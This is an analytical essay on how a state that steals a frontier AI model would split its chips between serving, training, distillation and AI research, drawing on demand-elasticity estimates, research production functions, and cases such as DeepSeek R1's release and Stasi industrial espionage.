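The best published estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy many companies' models through one connection. Demirer and colleagues separated the effect of price from that of quality by comparing companies that sold the same open model at different prices on the same day. Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, but this mostly reflects customers switching between sellers. Some of that switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software takes price into account when it chooses a seller. The elasticity of total demand must be lower, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that falling prices probably don't raise total spending in the short run.

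In a student thesis at New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped models by company and quality level and estimated an elasticity of 0.78. The estimate rises to 1.10 if less demand is assumed to exist outside OpenRouter.

Anthropic compared the tasks that business customers gave its Claude models in August 2025. Among otherwise similar tasks, customers used Claude 0.29 per cent less for those that cost 1 per cent more. Anthropic calls this result preliminary, and it comes from comparing different tasks, not the same task before and after a price change.

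Studies of ordinary cloud computing provide a rough check. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) lists an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and later estimates from about 0.5 to 0.94. Hull and Sattath know of no estimates for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most AI work.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for a state that starts from an even split, with m = 3 and square-root returns to training.

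| Estimate | Elasticity | Best serving share after theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tasks of different cost | 0.29 | 24% |
| Cloud computing, lowest later estimate | 0.5 | 31% |
| Lisk, groups of models | 0.78 | 42% |
| Lisk, smaller assumed market | 1.10 | 54% |
| Demirer and colleagues, sellers of one model | 1.11 | 54% |
| Cloud computing, Amazon in 2013 | 1.2 | 57% |

None of these estimates is close to 2. A large discount in the summer of 2026 produced a bigger response. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, OpenAI's Terra and Luna models were 60 and 90 per cent cheaper for most of a 19-day promotion, and their daily use rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. Taken at face value, these increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But about three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies. Both models were also less than three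 weeks old when the discount began, so their use might have grown anyway. They were used 38 per cent more in the six days after the promotion than during it, even though the price had doubled.

A state dividing up its own chips needs to know how much extra work people would find for a better model, rather than how readily they switch between suppliers. Demirer and colleagues provide some more direct evidence on this, finding that most major model releases in 2025 caused no unusual jump in OpenRouter's total token use. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet, for instance, mainly took users from older ones. Most use also went to models well below the best available, though programmers chose more capable models than translators did. This suggests that people wouldn't immediately use far more tokens with a stolen model than they had with the old one. The state might still need more chips, since a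 model four times as large would need four times as many to produce the same number of tokens.

Fortune (2026) reports similar signs from a later period. Cheaper tokens had not led to a surge in demand for the best models, and one index of spending on language models had started to fall by June. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed this to a split between a few technology-heavy companies that could afford the best models and everyone else, who used cheaper ones.

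Elasticity is probably higher over several years, because companies take time to reorganise their work around AI. Demirer and colleagues think this could explain why token use has grown so much even though short-run price changes have little effect. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models is "virtually unbounded", because a model that gives better answers when it reasons for longer can always use more compute. That seems too strong, since further reasoning is worth very little once a program works or a question has been answered correctly. But it may be close to true for software flaws or new drugs, where longer searches keep finding more of them.

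The best division also depends on the kind of user. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers as the most sensitive to price, followed by consumer chatbots, business software and, last, real-time uses such as industrial robots. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement. An intelligence service with a fixed list of targets would probably be among the least sensitive users. If the stolen model let it cover those targets with a third of its chips, it might return the rest.

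Price elasticities also can't measure demand for work that the old model couldn't do at any price. If the stolen model can break into networks that its predecessor could not, the state will want chips for this new use, even if its other users respond little to cost.

For existing uses, the best guess seems to be an elasticity somewhat below 1 in the first months after a theft. The state could then move a few chips into training, though it could easily need them back for new uses. An elasticity of 2 is possible over several years, but no one has measured it.

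### Does theft make training more or less valuable?

The illustration has so far kept the value of training the same before and after the theft. If most of the state's training was meant to catch up with the model it then steals, an extra training chip is worth less after the theft.

A stolen model makes other kinds of training more valuable. The state can fine-tune the model on its own documents, teach it to use domestic software, or train smaller models on its answers. It may also get further with the same compute by starting from a better model. Any improvement to the stolen model is worth more when more chips run it. If a training run makes the model 10 per cent more efficient, a state that serves it on 50,000 chips gains the equivalent of 5,000 more chips, while one that serves it on 75,000 gains 7,500. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many* that doubling a developer's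 compute more than doubles its output, because the developer can run more copies of a model that also needs less compute to run.

The next table shows the best serving share for m = 3 when the value of an extra training chip is halved, unchanged or doubled.

| Elasticity of demand | Training worth half as much | Unchanged | Training worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 31% | 23% |
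| 1 | 73% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 43% |

If theft doubles the value of training, the state should put more chips into training even at an elasticity of 2. If theft halves that value, the state should put nearly three-quarters of its chips into serving at an elasticity of 1. Knowing the purpose of its training is therefore at least as important to the state as knowing the elasticity of demand.

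Stealing a model could raise or lower the value of training for China. Its companies do a lot of catching up, which a stolen model could partly replace, but they also have the engineers to build on it, and many of their experiments would be useful whichever model came next. If the value of training fell, it would probably recover as the stolen model went out of date.

Some states have too few chips to train a useful model. Suppose a state has 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a model that beats the best open ones takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40 per cent utilisation the run would take about 450 days, and by then better open models would have been released. A shorter run would produce a model no better than the open ones already available. At any elasticity, a chip is worth more to this state in serving than in training, so it should use all its chips for serving until it runs out of useful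 work. It should already have been doing this with an open-weight model before the theft, so the theft would change which model it runs but not how it divides its chips.

Some of China's chips can only run models, not train them, so the choice is how to divide the roughly 670,000 H100-equivalents that can do both.

### Training the stolen model to be cheaper to run

Even a state that only wants to run the stolen model may have a reason to train. If it can use training to shrink the model without making it much worse, it can run more copies on the same chips.

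Suppose a training run of 10²⁵ operations produces a version of the stolen model that works just as well with 50 billion active weights instead of 200 billion. At two operations per active weight, the smaller version saves 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the run breaks even in operations after 33 trillion tokens. But the state is short of chip time, and the break-even in chip time comes sooner. An H100 training at 40 per cent utilisation does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 10,000 chips for about a month. At the 10 per cent utilisation assumed for serving, the smaller version saves 0.003 chip-seconds per token, so it has saved as much chip time as the run used after about 8 trillion tokens.

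How soon that happens depends on how much the state uses the model.

| Use | Tokens written a day | Time to repay the run |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist team of 1,000 | 800 million | 28 years |
| 10,000 hacking agents | 86 billion | 3 months |
| 250,000 agents | 2.2 trillion | 4 days |
| Public chatbot with 700 million users | 7 trillion | just over a day |

After the training run, the 100,000 chips that had supported 250,000 agents could support a million. The run isn't worth doing for an intelligence service that only wants to study the model.

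The weak point is the assumption that the small version is as good as the stolen original. A run of 10²⁵ operations could train a model with 50 billion active weights on about 33 trillion tokens, and is two and a half times the compute DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. It would probably produce a good model, but that model might not match the original on the hardest tasks, and the state may have stolen the original for those tasks.

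Villalobos' figures suggest that shrinking a model without losing quality could take far more compute. At the rate for pruning, cutting serving compute fourfold raises total training compute to about 2.6 times the original. If the stolen model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the state would need about 8 × 10²⁶ more, some 80 times the run in the example. The break-even would then be nearly 700 trillion tokens. With 250,000 agents, the state would need more than ten months to reach it, and by then it might well have a better model to run. The figures date from 2023 and describe pruning, while a thief would more likely use distillation, but they show that the break-even depends heavily on how much compute it takes to preserve quality.

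Distillation also requires computation to run the stolen model as the teacher. Processing all 33 trillion tokens of the student's training text would take another 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than training the student. Chips are efficient at processing text in bulk, so this estimate again assumes 40 per cent utilisation. The break-even rises to about 19 trillion tokens, which is still only nine days' work for 250,000 agents. The state could reduce the extra computation by using the teacher for only part of the text.

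The comparison also treats an hour on a training chip as equal to an hour on a serving chip. If the state has H20s to spare, a smaller model saves chips it has no other use for, while the training run takes up other Nvidia chips it badly needs. If training chips are worth twice as much to the state as serving chips, the break-even doubles. If the state uses the same chips for both, the break-even doesn't change.

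The American developer may already have done most of the shrinking. Villalobos describes commercial language models as optimised to need less compute to run, at the expense of extra training, which makes sense for companies with millions of users. A state that steals one of these models gets the benefit of that training without having to do it, but has less to gain from shrinking the model further. A model that the developer has not yet released is a better candidate, because it may be larger and the developer may not have made a version that needs less compute.

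The state can also serve its model more efficiently without any large training run. In July 2026, OpenAI attributed the efficiency of its GPT-5.6 models partly to better request routing and production software. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent and credited another of its models, Sol, with improving the serving software. If the state's engineers wrote software that doubled utilisation from 10 to 20 per cent, 100,000 chips would run 500,000 agents instead of 250,000. The state would then have less reason to shrink the model, because each token would take half the chip time and the break-even would rise to about 17 trillion tokens.

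OpenAI also suggests dividing a coding job between models, with Sol planning the work and Luna carrying out the well-defined parts. A state could do the same with the stolen model and a small open-weight one. If the stolen model generated a fifth of the tokens and the small one, with 20 billion active weights, generated the rest, the average token would take 28 per cent of the compute of a token from the stolen model. That saving is nearly as large as in the shrinking example, and it would not require taking any chips from training.

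## What changes if the stolen model is put to work on AI research?

A deployed model usually writes answers for a person or an agency. If it instead writes worked solutions for the next model to learn from, or designs an experiment, the chip running it is also helping to develop another model.

Using the stolen model for AI research makes the serving share harder to measure. If a state moves 20,000 chips from a public chatbot to running AI researchers, the chips still run the stolen model, but they now count towards development. Leading developers may soon use more chips in this way than for training. Dean expects a leading company at the end of 2027 to spend 28 per cent of its compute on synthetic data and AI researchers, and 20 per cent on training runs. Training runs also use some of their compute to run models, which produce practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

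China's H20s and other serving-only chips can do all of this work except the training itself.

### The stolen model as a teacher

A state can have the stolen model solve a large set of problems, throw out the wrong answers and train a student model on the rest. DeepSeek did something similar with its own reasoning model, R1. It trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the students with their teacher on three tests: AIME, a high-school mathematics contest; MATH, a broader and easier set of contest problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

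| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student, with a fifth of R1's active weights, kept 95 per cent of R1's MATH score but only about 70 per cent of its scores on the two harder tests. The 32B student came much closer to R1's scores, but it needs nearly as much compute per token as R1. The 7B student's results are discouraging for a state that hopes to shrink a stolen model by a similar ratio, to a quarter of its active weights, without losing quality.

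Distillation can still save a lot of training compute. Without a teacher, a developer would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match the students' GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Epoch AI finds the size of that difference suspicious and doesn't trust either test as a guide to general ability. OpenAI's "mini" models provide a broader check. They plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold overall, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably not close it.

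The teaching itself takes few chips. A stolen model with 200 billion active weights, running at the 250 tokens a second per chip assumed earlier, would take 185 chip-days to write 4 billion tokens. On 1,000 chips, it would need less than five days to write the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude.

Generating synthetic data on the scale that leading developers may use would take many chips. Dean sketched how OpenAI might have had GPT-4o write 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and kept about one in 16. The stolen model in the example would need 100,000 chips for more than seven months to write that many. A state short of chips would have to let a smaller model do most of the writing and save the stolen one for problems the smaller one gets wrong.

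### What the weights add to a public service

Anyone who can buy access to a model can train another model on its outputs, so for this purpose the weights are valuable mainly for what the service withholds. A customer sees the text the model produced, while someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gave to every alternative token. Distillation originally meant training a student model on those probabilities, which carry more information per token than the chosen tokens do.

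The thief can also use the teacher on far more text. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models by "codistillation", in which a small model learns alongside a much larger one that is still in training, so both see the same amount of data. Epoch AI thinks a company with only outside access would find this hard to copy. A thief couldn't copy it exactly, because the stolen teacher has already been trained, but it could run the teacher over as much of the student's training text as its chips allowed.

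Saving money is a weaker reason to steal. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens for GPT-5.5, so 100 billion tokens would cost $3 million. Generating them on the state's own chips would cost about $220,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Either sum is a small part of what MiniMax spends on R&D compute in a year.

Epoch AI describes four limits on distillation. Stealing the weights fully removes only one of them, which is that a developer can withhold its best model from customers. Small models distilled from the stolen one would still lose much of its ability. They might also do better on tests than in real use. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse when a task requires remembering many facts.

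The remaining limit is the trial and error needed to train a model to reason at length. A thief can apply reinforcement learning directly to the stolen model instead of training a student model, but would still need practice tasks, a way to check the answers, and chips. If the stolen model makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, one pass takes 10,000 chips about a day and a half, and training takes many passes.

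### Dividing chips between AI researchers and experiments

The stolen model can also do research. It can propose changes to a training method, write the code, run a test and interpret the result. The state then has to divide its research chips between running the model and running the experiments it designs.

Economists describe this kind of choice with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^a × E^(1−a), where R is research progress, L is research labour and E is experiment compute. The exponent a is about the percentage gain in progress from 1 per cent more labour. If AI does all the labour and uses a share s of the chips, leaving the rest for experiments, progress is proportional to s^a × (1 − s)^(1−a). This is highest when a/s = (1 − a)/(1 − s), so the best share for AI researchers is a.

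With a = 0.15, a state with 100,000 research chips should run AI researchers on 15,000 and experiments on 85,000. Giving the AI researchers too few chips wouldn't slow progress very much. If they got only 5,000, the state would lose about 7 per cent of its progress, while an even split would lose 24 per cent.

Dean's forecast implies roughly that exponent. At the end of 2027, the leading company in it uses 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for experiments, so the researchers get 6/41, or 0.15, of the compute used for the two combined. Dean keeps the 6 per cent from rising because more AI researchers would leave the company with too few chips to test its ideas.

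His figures for 2026 are 4 per cent and 6 per cent, which imply an exponent of 0.4. A Cobb-Douglas exponent shouldn't fall just because the AI researchers get better. The fall makes more sense if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. It may also come from Dean's starting figure for experiments, which is probably too low.

Spending gives another way to estimate the exponent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put the exponent *a* near 0.33. They found no data on what companies spend to run models for their own research, so outsiders cannot yet make the same estimate for AI labour.

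### Can research labour replace experiments?

In the Cobb-Douglas case, better AI researchers don't change the best division of chips. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, the state should run fewer AI researchers as they get better, because a few can keep all the experiment chips busy. If the two are good substitutes, it should run more and replace some experiments with careful thought.

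The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the inputs to research can replace each other. It is 0 when research needs them in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher when they replace each other more easily. The table starts from a state that runs AI researchers on 15 per cent of its research chips, the best share before the theft. The state then steals a model that does three or ten times as much research labour per chip.

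| σ | Best share for AI researchers after a threefold gain | Extra progress, threefold gain | Extra progress, tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 14% | 24% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 41% |
| 2.58 | 50% | 40% | 229% |

When σ is 0, even unlimited labour that used no chips would add only 18 per cent, because it would just release the last 15 per cent of the chips for experiments.

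The bottom row uses an estimate from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper uses data on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Research compute per researcher rose by about 2.58 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, so σ is 2.58.

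Whitfill and Wu then tried a second economic model, because bigger AI models may need bigger experiments. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its AI models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. When they counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. On this reading, adding researchers does not speed up research unless the number of large experiments also grows.

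The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed from a single report on how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in the second model, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong. The first model's estimate also varies, dropping to 1.49 when they use only the years since 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculate chip prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make labour and compute mild complements rather than substitutes.

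The argument depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, a state can try a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size test, and clever researchers can find more ways to save compute. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale. Barnett's finding that new training methods take more and more compute to develop supports them.

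Whitfill and Wu have since called their own earlier findings inconclusive, in 2026 work with Cunningham and colleagues. They now say it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. They suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. They also argue that predicting whether research will speed up requires knowing only how strongly it responds to better AI, not the exact production function.

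*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do, so human labour becomes a bottleneck. More copies of the same AI can't do those tasks, but a more capable AI can take over some of them. A state that steals a better model could therefore gain more than it would from running three times as many copies of its old one.

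### How much research can AI do in 2026?

AI agents at OpenAI do a good deal of research work unaided, but their success depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The low success rate on serving code would be a problem for a thief, who would urgently need such code to run the stolen model on chips it was never meant for.

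If the agents did 46 per cent of all research labour instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the labour would go 1.85 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller in practice, because people would have to find and fix the agents' failures. With an exponent of 0.15, even the full 1.85-fold speedup would make research as a whole only about 10 per cent faster.

All this takes a lot of compute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and top users $23,000. If half the list price is margin and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the median researcher keeps about 25 of them busy around the clock. A thousand researchers in China working the same way would need 25,000 H100-equivalents. That is about as many as China would free by cancelling all its final training runs, and a fifth of what Corvino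 thinks it uses for all model development.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has found rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours at that success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

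Models do worse where a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *TASTE*, Anthropic's Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model reported, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

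#### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whole companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

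The finding suggests that an exponent of 0.15 may be too low. If AI alone made research 1.5 times as fast, it would have to multiply labour by 15 with an exponent of 0.15, or by 3.4 with an exponent of a third. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, which would fit an exponent of about 0.3. People often misjudge their own productivity, though, and AI may also help in ways that don't amount to extra labour.

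The lack of a bottleneck at Anthropic is also weak evidence about a state under export controls. Anthropic has been adding compute quickly, so its AI researchers have not had to manage with a fixed number of chips.

#### Choosing better experiments

AI could help more by choosing experiments well than by supplying extra labour. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. On eight open-ended problems in AI development, a model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent carried it out on one H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. They recruited 24 experts, took the best human attempt at each problem and measured how much chip time a model needed to match it.

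Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models are mostly getting to good results sooner.

If this carried over to large-scale research, it would be more valuable to a thief than extra labour. Making every experiment chip 2.3 times as productive would roughly double research progress, whether σ is 0, 1 or 2.58. Extra labour does little when experiments are the bottleneck, but choosing experiments better produces more progress from the same chips.

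The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The comparison is unfair to the model, since the experts could see the score. But if Opus 5.5 lost as much, most of its lead would disappear.

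The models also rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement wasn't luck, which the best human experts took care to do. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 official solutions from models and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the human solutions either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the problems than to the models.

Longer thinking may also reduce the need for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. One chip running the example's stolen model takes about 13 minutes to write 200,000 tokens. If that much thinking saved even a few per cent of an experiment that uses 1,000 chips for a day, it would save far more chip time than it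 used.

Running AI models takes up much more of the budget when experiments are small. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 at list prices. At most $100 of that paid for the H100, so at least 64% went on running AI models. The best share of chips for running AI researchers therefore depends on the size of the experiments, and could be half or more for tests that fit on one chip but a tiny fraction for those that take thousands.

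#### Could research speed itself up without more chips?

If AI improved AI research enough, progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and export controls would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require AI research to become at least 15 per cent more productive with each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent, though they think it has been rising.

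Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this estimate leaves out the gain from choosing experiments better, which in their test raises the value of experiment compute by about another 15 per cent for each point. Including that gain makes self-sustaining acceleration possible over most of the plausible range, but only if AI runs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the acceleration can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending. Leading developers probably already spend a larger share than that on experiments.

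### Does a state short of chips gain more or less than a rich one?

Research labour from AI seems most useful to a state with few people and many chips. China has plenty of people but is short of chips. In an invented example, a state has 100,000 research chips, a company has a million, and each employs 5,000 human researchers. Doing one person's work takes four chips with the old model and one and a third with a model three times as productive. As before, the best share for labour is 15 per cent with the old model.

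In the Cobb-Douglas case, labour should make up 15 per cent of the combined total of chips and human labour, with human labour measured in chips. Before the theft, the state's researchers do the work of 20,000 chips. That is more than 15 per cent of the combined total of 120,000, so the state shouldn't run any AI researchers. After the theft, the same people are equivalent to only 6,700 chips. Labour should now total 16,000 chips, so the state should move 9,300 chips from experiments to AI researchers.

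| σ | Chips the state moves to AI researchers | Extra progress, state | Extra progress, company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 9,300 | 5% | 16% |
| 2.58 | 46,700 | 24% | 38% |

The state gains less in every row because it already has one researcher for every 20 chips, while the company has one for every 200. An AI that replaces a researcher also saves an American company more money than a Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

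A stolen model that chose experiments better would help both in roughly the same proportion, if their researchers were equally good at choosing them. Chinese researchers may have less to learn about this than most. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with "great research taste" and thinks a shortage of compute pushes companies to look for efficient methods.

Unlike the state in the example, China could run its AI researchers on H20s and Huawei chips that are of little use for large training experiments. If the state in the example had another 50,000 chips of this kind and already ran AI researchers on them, the theft would raise its progress by 14 per cent instead of 5 in the Cobb-Douglas case, without taking any chips from its experiments. If σ is 0, the state would still gain nothing, because it already had enough researchers.

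## Do those who get technology for free stop developing their own?

The calculations so far assume that a state puts each chip to its most valuable use. Nobody has observed a state making that choice with a stolen AI model, but companies and governments have often obtained technology that someone else paid to develop. The closest case in AI began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was not far behind the best American models. Chinese developers could have cancelled their own training runs and run R1 instead.

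### What Chinese companies did after R1

Tencent adopted DeepSeek's R1 and kept training its own model, Hunyuan. Its chairman, Pony Ma, said the company would use both, according to Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*. In March 2025 its president, Martin Lau, told reporters that it would put more money into Hunyuan, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

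Tencent was also buying many chips to serve models. Its capital spending more than tripled in 2024, to 76.7 billion yuan. Nearly half of that came in the last quarter, and Jiemian attributes that quarter's jump largely to chips for running models. R1 can't have caused the jump, because the quarter ended three weeks before its release. Tencent then planned another sharp rise, according to Fortune's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). Tencent had evidently decided to serve AI on a large scale before R1 came out, and R1 gave it a better model to serve.

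Tencent kept developing its Hunyuan models after its chatbot, Yuanbao, started offering R1 in February 2025. That May it told analysts that its stockpile of high-end chips was large enough to continue training "for a few more generations" and that it was looking for ways to serve models more efficiently, according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations" despite US ban*. Washington had just stopped sales of the H20, so Tencent had reason to sound reassuring, but its later spending suggests that it did intend to keep developing models. It spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025 and expected to more than double its spending on new AI products in 2026, according to Moomoo's *Tencent Q4 2025 earnings conference call*, though these figures don't separate training from serving. AllMind's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* records that by the first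 quarter of 2026 a new Hunyuan model was running in 131 of Tencent's own products, including Yuanbao.

Tencent's cloud customers were the first to go short of chips. In May 2026 the company said that its cloud business had long lacked chips and had not been actively renting them out, to keep enough for internal use (Yicai Global, *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*). Tencent said only in the autumn, after the new American rules, that a future Hunyuan model might take longer.

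Like Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba kept developing their own models after R1 came out. Baidu connected R1 to its search engine in February 2025, released a new version of its own Ernie model a month later and published that version's weights in June. Alibaba released a new generation of its Qwen models about three months after R1.

01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, did give up training very large models, but it began to do so before R1 was released. In mid-December 2024 the company told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. By the end of the month Alibaba had made offers to pre-training staff and its cloud division had absorbed the infrastructure team. Lee's reason was that only the technology giants could afford to train very large models;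 01.AI's revenue for the year was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million). He still planned to train models up to the size of Yi-Lightning, the company's 2024 model.

R1 seems to have ended those plans too. The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* reports that 01.AI stopped training its own large language models and now relies entirely on DeepSeek's. In March 2025, 01.AI launched a platform for setting up DeepSeek's models inside other companies (zhangxinyue, *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption*, 2025).

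This probably reduced training in China very little. 01.AI rented all its chips from cloud companies, which could rent them to someone else, and Alibaba gained engineers for its own very large models.

Baichuan, another well-known start-up, narrowed its work to medicine. It trained its first medical model, M1, from scratch and published it in January 2025. For M2, released that August, it started from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. The free weights, which came from Alibaba and not from DeepSeek, replaced a pre-training run. Stolen weights might have the same effect.

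Lee expected many more to follow. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025) reports his forecast that the field would shrink to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. That hasn't happened so far. MiniMax was still paying for R&D compute eight months after R1's release, and Moonshot has since built the very large Kimi K3. The Next Web reported in 2026 that MiniMax and Z.ai had gone public and that Moonshot planned to, while 01.AI was preparing to go public as a seller of business software.

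Money seems to explain better than chips which companies stopped developing their own models. 01.AI couldn't pay for large training runs with or without R1. The companies that could pay treated R1 as an extra model to serve, and none of the big ones is known to have cancelled a major run because of it. They may have cancelled some quietly, or trained less than they otherwise would have. No company publishes how many chips it moves between serving and training.

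### How an open release differs from a theft

Everyone got R1 on the same day, so a company that only served it offered nothing its rivals couldn't. This gave Tencent and Alibaba a commercial reason to keep training their own models. By contrast, a state that doesn't release a stolen model publicly has something its domestic rivals lack, and a company it gives a copy to may feel less pressure to build its own.

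DeepSeek also published a paper on how it trained R1, which helped other developers train reasoning models. Stolen weights come without such an explanation, so they help the thief less with its own training.

Other differences would make a thief more likely to keep training. Chinese companies could expect DeepSeek to publish a successor to R1, but a thief can't count on a second theft. If it breaks up its training teams, it may have nothing to replace the stolen model with when that model goes out of date. A thief might also serve its model much less, since a government hiding a theft couldn't offer it to anyone with a phone, the way Tencent offered R1.

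It also matters how far ahead the free model is. R1 was strong, but Alibaba had a strong model of its own, Qwen2.5-Max, ready within days. The R1 case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a stolen model a year ahead of anything in China.

### East Germany: twenty years of stolen technology

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, stole Western technology throughout the 1970s and 1980s and kept an electronic index of what it received. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the surviving index to estimate how the spying affected the country's economy.

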